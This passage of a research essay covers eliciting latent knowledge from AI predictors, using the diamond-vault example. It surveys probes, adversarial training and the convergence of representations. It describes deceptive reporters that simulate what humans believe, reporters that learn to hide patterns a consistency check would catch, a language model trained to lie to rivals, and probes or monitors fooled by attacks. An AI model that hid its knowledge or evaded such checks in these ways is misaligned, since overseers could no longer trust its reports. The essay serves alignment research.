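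An image classifier must combine its evidence to produce one label, but a predictor that outputs video does not have to compute whether the diamond is there. It might still do so once and reuse the result, because the diamond's absence affects many later events, such as what the camera shows if the screen rips. Nothing guarantees this, however, so experiments with classifiers probably make translation look easier than it would be in the vault.

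Even the long list would fit into about 1,550 characters of plain text, or some 250 words. The human simulator in ARC's complexity argument must be far longer, because it contains a whole model of how people understand the world. The picture reader is so short only because people answer this one question by looking at the picture. For hidden cues to make an honest translator longer than a human simulator in general, a human concept would have to depend on vastly more than a thousand cues, with no pattern to shorten the list.

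### What the training labels reward

The owners label the training cases by looking at the picture. All the labels are correct, but training on them still penalises reporters that use the cues, because the majority of the cues disagrees with the label about 700 times in a million cases and the picture never does. Training therefore favours the picture reader even over the 20-bit reporter, which is at least as short.

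A better translator would combine the two sources. Suppose it reports what the picture shows unless the picture shows a diamond and fewer than 480 cues agree. It would make about 2 errors in a million training cases and catch about 97% of the thefts behind a screen. If the predictor has computed the total, this translator needs only about 50 bits, for two variables and a threshold. But the extra 30 bits don't improve its accuracy in training, because none of the training cases contains a hidden theft.

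A few correctly labelled hidden thefts in the training data would change the result. The picture reader gets every one of them wrong, so the reporter that uses only the cues makes fewer errors than it does once such thefts exceed 7 in 10,000 training cases. Ignoring the penalty on its length, the combined reporter needs only a few per million to do better than the picture reader. But someone has to know that the thefts happened in order to label them. A trusted operator could stage them, though a reporter might then learn to recognise the operator's screens instead of using the cues.

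Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to stop imperfect data from favouring the human simulator. One is to penalise only answers that a person is confident are worse than an alternative. This would not help here, because people are confident when the picture is clear. Another is to find the few training examples that most affect whether training produces a simulator, and relabel or discard them. In the example, these would be the 700 or so cases in which the cues mislead. Without them, the picture reader and the reporter that uses the cues would score equally, so the scores would still not favour the honest one.

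A third suggestion is to train on less data, because ten thousand examples would contain only about 7 misleading ones. Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of learning from less data could favour the simulator, for instance by letting the reporter reuse what the predictor has learned about how people answer questions.

### Cues in many places

Models seem to use scattered cues. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, the ordinary classifier gave some weight even to inputs only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored inputs whose correlation fell below a threshold.

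Scattered cues weaken several proposals for finding an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center describes contest entries that would penalise a reporter for the number of the predictor's variables it reads. The hope was that the direct translator would need only a few intermediate results. In the example, the penalty favours the picture reader, which uses one variable, over the reporter that counts the cues, which uses a thousand.

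Other entries would train many reporters and show each one a random part of the predictor. This would work surprisingly well in the example. A random tenth of the variables would leave out the picture variable nine times in ten and include about 100 cues, and the majority of those cues would be right about 84% of the time. But that result depends on a single variable summing up the whole picture. A real picture shows the diamond in many pixels, and a tenth of them would be enough to guess what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center replies that if simulators need far fewer variables than translators, almost any random part large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation.

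The same reply describes a predictor that keeps a list of statements about the world in some internal language. Where each statement is stored might depend on the order in which the predictor noticed things, so a reporter that always read the same variables would not reliably find the statement it needed. Translation would therefore be difficult even if every statement used only ordinary concepts such as diamonds and thieves.

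### A name that fits only the training data

A short translator also has to read the right variable. Someone looking for the predictor's "diamond" variable would test candidates on the training cases and find that the picture variable matches every time, while the total of the cues matches 99.93% of the time. They would then label the picture variable "diamond", although it means "the picture shows a diamond".

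Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced almost exactly this confusion in a language model, Gemma-2-9B. The model's instructions give it a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should reveal to an ally but reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded the model for doing so until it lied to every rival in the test. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to detect the true bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels can't be used to tell which of the two the probe detects.

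On conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUC of 0.006, where 0.5 is guessing. It ranked nearly every case backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same internal values, so the information was clearly still there. This second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may be reading a stored copy of the bit, which appears in the model's instructions.

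Probes fitted only on allies sometimes still worked with rivals. In two models that gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. In another test, two probes were both perfect on allies under one set of instructions, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. When the training data can't separate two meanings, a probe may learn either one. Jayabahu's experiment fixed this by including labelled lies in the training data. The equivalent for the vault would be labelled hidden thefts, which its owners don't have.

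Similar failures also occur when researchers don't intend them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes from earlier work, most of which scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a set of true and false answers. All the false answers came from a model instructed to play a character who gets facts wrong, and all the true ones came from a model with its normal instructions, so a probe could tell them apart by the instructions alone. Many of the probes failed when true and false answers appeared under the same instructions, and one scored only 0.171 on the model Gemma 4.

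Broader training data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying was nearly perfect on that kind but scored about 0.28 on other types of truth and falsehood. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. So a short, general translation existed, but training on narrow data had not produced it.

A translation that uses features people can describe may still fail on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal values into many separate features, which researchers can then describe in words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on such features with ordinary logistic regression, using test examples that differed from the training examples. Some were in a different language, for instance, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes built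 on autoencoder features often performed worse on these examples than logistic regression did.

### Weak points in the reporter

A planner makes rare errors much more important. If it examined a million plans that involved a theft behind a screen, and the cues varied independently from plan to plan, the reporter that relies on them would approve about 700. Deliberate interference is worse, because reversing 51 correct cues changes the verdict in the typical case where 550 are correct, whereas reversing 51 at random would still leave about 545 correct. The planner is searching for plans that pass, and one that happened to disturb the light on the wall in just the right places would do so.

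This is a problem for the predictor as much as for the reporter. If the interference misleads the predictor too, there is no knowledge left to report. If the predictor retains the knowledge because it has other evidence, a brittle reporter may still fail to report it.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate the two in language models. They altered true and false statements in ways that either preserved the meaning or changed the truth value predictably. They added typing errors, negated sentences, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, or translated the text into French and Spanish. In most earlier studies, researchers trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on something else, so the probe itself could have caused a failure. Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on the altered text.

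The new probes still got worse. For one version of Llama 3.1, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but the scores fell as the text became less like what the model would expect. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true produced scores that fell even more steeply. On a broad test of general knowledge, scores also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

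The results suggest that part of the brittleness is in the model's knowledge, or at least in how the model stores it. A simple probe might miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, but the model's own answers don't suggest that it could use such information. An honest reporter for this kind of model should sometimes answer "I don't know."

Probes also have weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that they struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations, which also cause trouble for the models themselves. According to Jayabahu, earlier work on deliberate attacks found that monitors that judge text piece by piece are highly vulnerable, while some that combine evidence from the whole text resist such attacks. Adversarial training is another possible defence.

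### The conclusion without the cue

Narrow elicitation removes much of the apparent difficulty. The owners want to know whether the diamond is there, and the reporter can tell them without mentioning the wall. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. Someone asks the AI whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's own description has stayed the same, but it should answer yes, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks as it did before. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair, even if the replacement relied on physics that people do not understand.

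Christiano and colleagues care about why things look normal. The camera may show a diamond because there is one in front of it, or because someone made the picture look right. The reporter only has to distinguish these explanations. In the thousand-cue example, a one-word answer is enough, whatever the predictor used to work it out.

The model may also need hidden cues to detect the theft at all. Once the screen is up, the picture looks the same to the owners whether or not the diamond is there, so they can only guess. If 550 cues suggest that the diamond is gone and 450 suggest that it is still there, which is a typical split, the odds that it is gone are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million to 1. A predictor that ignored faint cues would be easier to understand in this respect, but it could detect the theft no better than the owners can. Making the model's features more human could therefore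 solve the translation problem by removing the information that the owners need.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* objects that a set of factual questions and answers cannot determine how a human concept applies in very unfamiliar situations. When people meet something new, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. A set of answers about whether a diamond is on a pedestal contains no information about what people care about. If so, someone who knew exactly what people mean by "diamond" today still could not predict what they would mean by it in a strange enough future.

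Hidden cues make the objection more concrete. Suppose a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the pedestal, where it scatters light much as before. The cues still point to "present", but the owners would probably say they had lost the diamond, because they wanted a jewel. ARC would not count a wrong answer as a failure if the question was ambiguous, and a cautious owner could reject any plan with such a result. But a reporter trained only on clear cases has not been trained to recognise unclear ones, and it may answer "present" with full confidence. The reply works for thefts, which are clear to anyone who knows what happened, but it is less convincing for stranger plans.

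### Linked questions

If a single answer is unreliable, the owners could ask several questions whose answers should agree. Stuart Armstrong discusses this idea in *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, using the example of a picture of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after a small change. If the network also reported whether the object had fur or wings, it would still report fur and no wings, and the contradiction would reveal the error. An attacker could try to change those answers too, but Armstrong hopes this gets harder with every additional feature to fake.

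A commenter replied that the network may have called the pig an airliner precisely because the attack made it detect wings and no fur. Suppose that changing one internal value by *d* costs an attacker *d*² in effort, and that the attacker wants to change the sum of *n* values by *D*. It is cheapest to change each by *D*/*n*, at a total cost of

*n* × (*D*/*n*)² = *D*²/*n*.

Spreading the change over 100 values therefore carries a hundredth of the penalty of making it in one. On this view, fur and wings would be nearly as easy to fake as the final label, because they too are sums of many smaller features.

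Some experimental evidence supports Armstrong. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found on two sets of images that attacks became harder the more tasks they had to disrupt at once. Training a network on several tasks also tended to make it more robust on each one. This suggests that linked questions make attacks harder, but not that they make them impossible.

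Checking whether answers are consistent would not expose a human simulator, because its answers already fit together. If asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the pedestal is carrying any weight and whether a screen is blocking the camera, it will say yes, yes and no. A deceived person would give the same answers, and a deceived person's beliefs can be consistent. The questions would, however, catch an attack that changed one answer but not the others.

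The simplest linked questions are a question and its negation. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), used them to look for truth inside language models without any labels. Let *p*⁺ be the probability that a probe gives to a statement and *p*⁻ the probability that it gives to the opposite statement. Their method searches for a probe that minimises

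[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes assigning 0.5 to both. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy such conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy them. Let *h* be 1 if the question has a given property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero. "The picture shows a diamond" is such a property, so the picture reader would get a perfect score.

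In the experiments, the search often found a wrong feature, though the proof does not show that it will. Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to film reviews saying, at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, which makes them small-scale human simulators, and did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. When the researchers described only Alice's general attitude to a topic, not her opinion of the particular text, almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on the affected examples.

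Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler check. Suppose when a robber comes, there is normally a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance somebody tampers with the camera to make everything look fine. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time, but people think it has no effect. Under these plans, the picture shows a safe diamond about half the time.

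The human simulator explains each of these pictures as a person would, by supposing with equal probability that the vault worked or that someone tampered. Overall, it puts the chance of tampering and the chance that the diamond is safe at 25% each, but it almost never reports both together, whereas independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two are independent. The owners could therefore penalise reporters that report both together much less often than they would if the two were independent.

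A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It could start with a person's answers, look for pairs whose correlation would seem suspicious, and adjust them. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, but the reporter might not need the whole predictor to get it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the human one could be enough, even if the predictor were a trillion times larger. Producing answers that look consistent could then take less computation than translating.

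The owners could also test answers by intervening in the predictor. The Alignment Research Center discusses a proposal in which the owners make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that reverses one answer, let the predictor recompute what follows, and check whether the other answers change sensibly. For example, if the diamond is no longer on the pedestal, the pedestal should no longer be carrying its weight.

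Scattered cues could make an honest reporter fail this test. If a reporter counts the cues, the smallest change that reverses its verdict is to flip 51 of them. That change does not remove the diamond from the rest of the predictor's calculations, so the answer about the weight might stay the same. If the predictor instead keeps the total in one variable and uses it to work out everything else, changing that variable would change the other answers too.

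A bad reporter, meanwhile, could pass the test. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When someone alters the signal, the reporter decodes it as a description of an imaginary situation and gives the answers a person would give about that situation. The smallest change that reverses an answer is then a change to the signal, and all the related answers are consistent with the reversed one.

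Contestants also proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agreed. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and may favour simulators if those are more common. Christiano and colleagues would instead train a varied group and reject a plan if any member reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when people see nothing wrong is probably not simulating them, so one dissenting reporter that had learned to use the cues could save the diamond. The method would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another, because an alarm would then be weak evidence about the vault.

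## Can training bring a model's features closer to ours, and at what cost?

A reporter's job would be easier if the predictor already used concepts like ours. That might happen on its own, if capable models tend to learn the same concepts as people. Developers could also train a model to use features closer to ours. They can already do this to some extent with image classifiers, but it lowers accuracy and takes more computation.

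### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, gave a reason for optimism in 2021. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that very little of the information in a system matters far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, for example, but its temperature, pressure and volume predict most of its effects on anything outside the container. The hypothesis is that such short summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth treats this as an empirical claim that needs testing.

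*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept is certain to have a translation. Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light on the far wall, and let Λ be whether the diamond is there. Λ is a natural latent if

- *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry no further information about each other once we know Λ, and
- either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

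Suppose a predictor makes the same forecasts as we do but explains the connection between the weight and the light with its own variable *M*. Then Λ must be a function of *M*. If *M* didn't determine whether the diamond was there, either the weight or the light still would. Each would then carry information about the other beyond what *M* provides, so *M* would not fully explain the connection. A direct translator needs the function from *M* to Λ.

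In the example with a thousand faint cues, "the diamond is there" nearly meets both conditions. The cues are independent of one another once we know whether the diamond is there, and the majority of any 500 of them is right almost 99% of the time. *Natural Latents* also suggests why a predictor might compute such a variable. If a system has to predict some observations from others and can pass only limited information between them, it will often represent the natural latent as an intermediate step. The predictor would then add up the cues itself, so an honest reporter could be short.

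But the guarantee doesn't limit the function's length, and training may still not select that function. In the example, the labels favour the variable that represents what the picture shows.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if the hypothesis were false. He thinks Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters, and he gives that view about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. In the extreme case he describes, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI.

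He illustrates this with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. The model contains human concepts in a sense, because it simulates people, but the AI never reasons with those concepts. To instruct it, someone would have to specify the instruction at the quantum level. A reader objected that such an AI could use our concepts when it needed them, just as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without thinking about relativity. Wentworth replied that the AI could simulate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then choose the sound that achieved its goal. In an exam, it might do better by predicting the grader's response than by thinking about what the question means.

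This is a human simulator, and the AI would use it because its own model is so good. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and does not think this outcome is the most likely. Another participant expected that training on large amounts of English would teach a model to translate its own concepts reliably into English. The counterargument was that a model can predict a philosopher's words without representing the philosopher's beliefs. For example, it might track the sound waves in one part of a room, and its answers would become meaningless once the philosopher left.

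In his own comment on the post, Yudkowsky takes a milder view than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand". But Del Rivo expected alien concepts to appear in physics, among other places. On either view, the location of a diamond is one of the safer things to ask an AI about.

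### Are models converging?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they give both the same items and list each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model's internal space. The score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks from a varied set were also more similar to one another by this measure.

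Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures, but the score for this resemblance reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

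They offer several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. In an idealised world, they also derive the result mathematically. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. If *f*(*a*) is its list of internal values for observation *a*, the best solution satisfies

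*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. The right-hand side depends only on how often things happen together in the world, so a model trained on pictures and one trained on text would arrive at the same similarities.

The derivation requires every observation to identify the underlying event exactly. The vault's camera does not meet this condition, because a safe diamond and a hidden theft can look the same. Huh and colleagues suggest that when one source contains less information than another, representations learned from them can agree only to the extent that the sources share information. If a person watches only the picture and a predictor also uses the light on the wall, their representations could therefore remain different however capable both became.

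The picture of reality that models come to share also need not be a human one. If describing the world in terms of quantum fields gave the best predictions, the same pressures could lead every powerful model to do so. Some of the evidence does involve people, such as the finding that the distances between colours that models learn from text resemble those that people perceive. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

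Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common scores rise with a model's size even when the two models have nothing in common. If two unrelated layers have *d*₁ and *d*₂ independent values of variance 1, and researchers compare them on *n* items, the total squared covariance between them averages

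*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1),

which grows as the layers get wider. Deeper models have an advantage too, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and a longer search finds better matches by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that captions, for instance, no longer matched their pictures. They recalculated the score many times and counted only agreement that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure then disappeared. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. The problem has little effect on the neighbour score, because two unrelated models share on average only *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours, or 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,001 items. A score of 0.16 would therefore be well above chance, though the models would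 still differ on most neighbours.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what models' representations are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons of local and global agreement changed both the scale and the kind of structure at once. The evidence is thinnest for systems like the vault's predictor, which predict the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

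### Agreement without us

Adversarial examples that fool many networks are also evidence of convergence. Tsipras and colleagues explain this transfer with their artificial task of one strong input and many weak ones. Any classifier that reaches high accuracy on the task must use the weak inputs, even if it learns from a separate sample of data. An attacker who shifts each weak input toward the wrong label will therefore fool all of these classifiers without knowing anything about them individually.

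This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that different learners find the same structure in the same data, but counts against its claim that people use this structure too. Side-by-side tests by Veerabadran and colleagues showed that two networks can agree about a picture for reasons that hardly affect a person.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the hypothesis is about concepts and the shared patterns may be only cues. Li and colleagues found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, so some of the agreement between networks probably comes from similar training rather than from the world.

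Transfer between models would make a translation more useful for ELK, because a method that found the right variables in one predictor might work on the next. But it would not make the translation shorter. If all the models represented the vault in the same alien way, comparing them would not reveal that it was alien.

### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training is the best-studied way of changing which features a network uses. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error on pictures *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training solves

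min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where *L* is the error, E is the average over the data, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part finds the weights that do best against those changes.

In practice, training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the attack begins with a small random change to the picture. It then moves each pixel value by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps in whichever direction raises the error, limiting the total change to 8 steps. After ten rounds, training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the altered pictures. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary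 one.

In the artificial task, training against an attacker leaves the classifier with only the strong input. A weak input with weight *w* adds 0.03*w* on average to the score for the right answer, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.06 subtracts 0.06*w*. The net effect is an average loss of 0.03*w*, so the best weight is zero, and the same holds for all 10,000 weak inputs. Accuracy without an attack falls from about 99.9% to 95%. Under attack it stays at 95%, while the ordinary classifier is almost always wrong.

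In the vault, the same training might teach the predictor to ignore the light on the far wall.

### The price in accuracy

Early results with real pictures followed the same pattern. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.20% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The table shows their results when they trained and attacked networks with increasingly large changes to the pictures.

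| Largest change to a pixel value | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps of 255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 steps | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 steps | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

In experiments with only a few training pictures, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank with more data and eventually became a loss. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" concludes that the two may conflict by nature, because the most accurate classifier has to use fragile features.

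*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this trade-off is "not intrinsic" for real pictures. In the artificial task, the strong input is wrong 5% of the time, so no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. In standard collections of photographs, pictures from different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both. The paper attributes the loss to the training methods. Better methods might avoid it, but such a classifier could exist without anyone being able to train it.

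The methods have improved since then, but they still reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attacks of up to 8 steps. The best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

A fairer comparison is with ordinary networks of the same design. Robust models scored lower than these by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on the harder CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use an ordinary network of a related design instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed. In two cases, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by about 0.4 points.

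More computation helps only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial training pictures and fitted the error to a formula that, for perfect artificial pictures, is

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of pictures, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Even with unlimited training pictures, the estimated time to reach that level is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available at the time. The estimate assumes existing methods, so a better training algorithm could change it.

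### More readable features

Adversarial training also changes what a network's features look like. In the main experiment of *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues adjusted one photograph until the network's last layer before the output responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. The adjusted picture still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but it came to resemble the second when they used an adversarially trained one. This worked even for photographs of things the network had never seen in training.

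In another test, Engstrom and colleagues picked one value in that layer and changed a picture to make the value as large as possible. With ordinary networks, the patterns that appeared usually meant nothing to a person, but with robust networks they were recognisable, such as stripes or red limbs. In robust networks, increasing the same value also gave the same kind of pattern from different starting pictures. A researcher looking for the diamond inside a predictor would much prefer features like these.

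They explain the result by the choice of Δ. If Δ contains only changes that people ignore, training makes the network ignore more of them too. They call this a human "prior", a preference that training imposes on which features a network may learn. But their evidence was mostly sample pictures, and they did not test what people see.

### Human concepts or smoother alien ones

Later studies with human participants had more mixed results. Feather and colleagues, for example, found that people still had more trouble recognising metamers from robust networks than natural pictures.

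Bartoldson and colleagues compared their best network's mistakes with people's. Under attack, the network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, then classified those 2,629. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

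People shared about one in nine of the network's mistakes, which is good evidence that some of its features resemble ours. But in 1,902 pictures, nearly three-quarters of its mistakes, the right class was still recognisable. Without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.49%, and the researchers estimate that people would score about 96%. Three researchers are a very small sample, and the estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every picture the network got right. The attack also targeted the network, not people. Still, the gap is too large to come from a few doubtful labels.

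We should expect this result because adversarial training requires a network's answer to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, and many functions meet that requirement without matching human categories. For example, a network that labels green pictures "frog" can meet this requirement, because a small change doesn't remove a green background. Adversarial training therefore removes unfamiliar cues that small changes easily reverse, but keeps unfamiliar cues that are harder to reverse.

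Robust training also acts mainly on images close to ordinary pictures. In measurements by Salvatore and colleagues, even the most robust networks confidently assigned images to each class that were far more varied than real photographs of it. Robust training had made the networks' categories much smaller and smoother, but they still didn't match human ones.

Choosing a larger or better Δ might bring the categories closer together, but it requires knowledge of the concept that training is supposed to teach. To train a predictor to recognise the diamond, the developers would have to decide which changes leave the diamond in place, including changes of lighting and viewing angle in Δ and leaving out the swap for a glass copy. The 727 invalid pictures show that a simple limit on pixel values doesn't pick out the right changes for horses and birds, and nobody could write out the right set for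 plans that people don't understand.

### Forcing compatibility

The proposal from ARC's prize contest to reward a predictor for using human concepts went under the name "force ontological compatibility". Training would minimise something like

prediction error + λ × (mismatch with human concepts),

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The main objection was that the penalty might cost too much accuracy for developers to accept it. The same reply mentioned a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that was attempting something similar.

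Adversarial training gives a rough idea of how much computation and accuracy a compatibility penalty might take. ARC wants a method that needs little more computation than ordinary training and predicts about as well. Adversarial training meets neither requirement. It increases the computation for each step ninefold and lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.6 points, which means about two and a half times as many errors as an ordinary network of the same design makes. The comparison is imperfect, since adversarial training protects against attackers, which a compatibility penalty would not have to do. A penalty aimed directly at concepts could need less computation and lose less accuracy.

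How much the penalty would reduce accuracy depends on how far the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. If the best concepts for prediction are close to human ones, the penalty would reduce accuracy only a little, but the predictor would probably have learned those concepts anyway. If they are far from human ones, the penalty would have to change the predictor more and would reduce accuracy more. The penalty would be most useful between these extremes, where several sets of concepts predict almost equally well and a small penalty could determine which set the predictor learns.

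The developers would also need a way to measure the mismatch. They might ask people which situations are alike, then reward the predictor for representing those situations similarly. But people who saw only the forecast videos would say that a safe diamond and a theft hidden behind a screen were identical. The reward would then push the predictor to represent the two the same way and lose the information the owners wanted from it. To avoid this, the developers would need judgments from people who knew about the theft.

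## Has translation been tested where the concepts really differ?

Researchers have mostly tested methods of eliciting knowledge on language models that hide or fail to state something people already have words for, such as a fact about geography, arithmetic or a user's gender. The closest thing to a test with unfamiliar concepts comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without seeing any human games.

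### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the vault in which the researchers always know the truth. They trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. Bob's errors follow a rule, so they resemble a person's mistaken beliefs more than random noise.

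| Question | When Bob answers yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | When its longitude is above 0 |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | When it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this sum correct? | When the first digit is one too high |
| Is this review positive? | When it contains a word from a list of positive words |

With 12 sets of questions and eight base models, they produced 96 such models. They fitted linear probes to the models' internal values using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The vault's owners can also label only easy cases. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either one.

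Most of the probes learned the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this as

gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's cases. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, about 75% of the way up. When only the name changed and the questions were no harder than in training, it recovered 89%.

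This success depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but some on later layers followed whatever the model was about to say. Jayabahu's probes, which also learned only from honest conversations, sometimes ranked nearly every lie backwards, so the vault's owners could not count on the better outcome. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues to Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap. It recovered only 15% when fitted to all the questions, even though its main attraction was that it could use questions nobody can label.

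Mallen and colleagues also tested a method that only flags unusual cases. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case fell from that pattern. With the best probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. Flagging a case requires less translation than answering the question, because the method doesn't have to identify what is unusual about it. However, the probes it used were trained on human labels.

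None of the 12 sets of questions tests an ontology mismatch, because the models had learned from human text and the questions concern ordinary facts. Mallen and colleagues say they could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because they couldn't have scored the probes. That is a good reason to choose questions with known answers, but scoring the probes doesn't require a model that shares our concepts.

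### Describing internal activity in words

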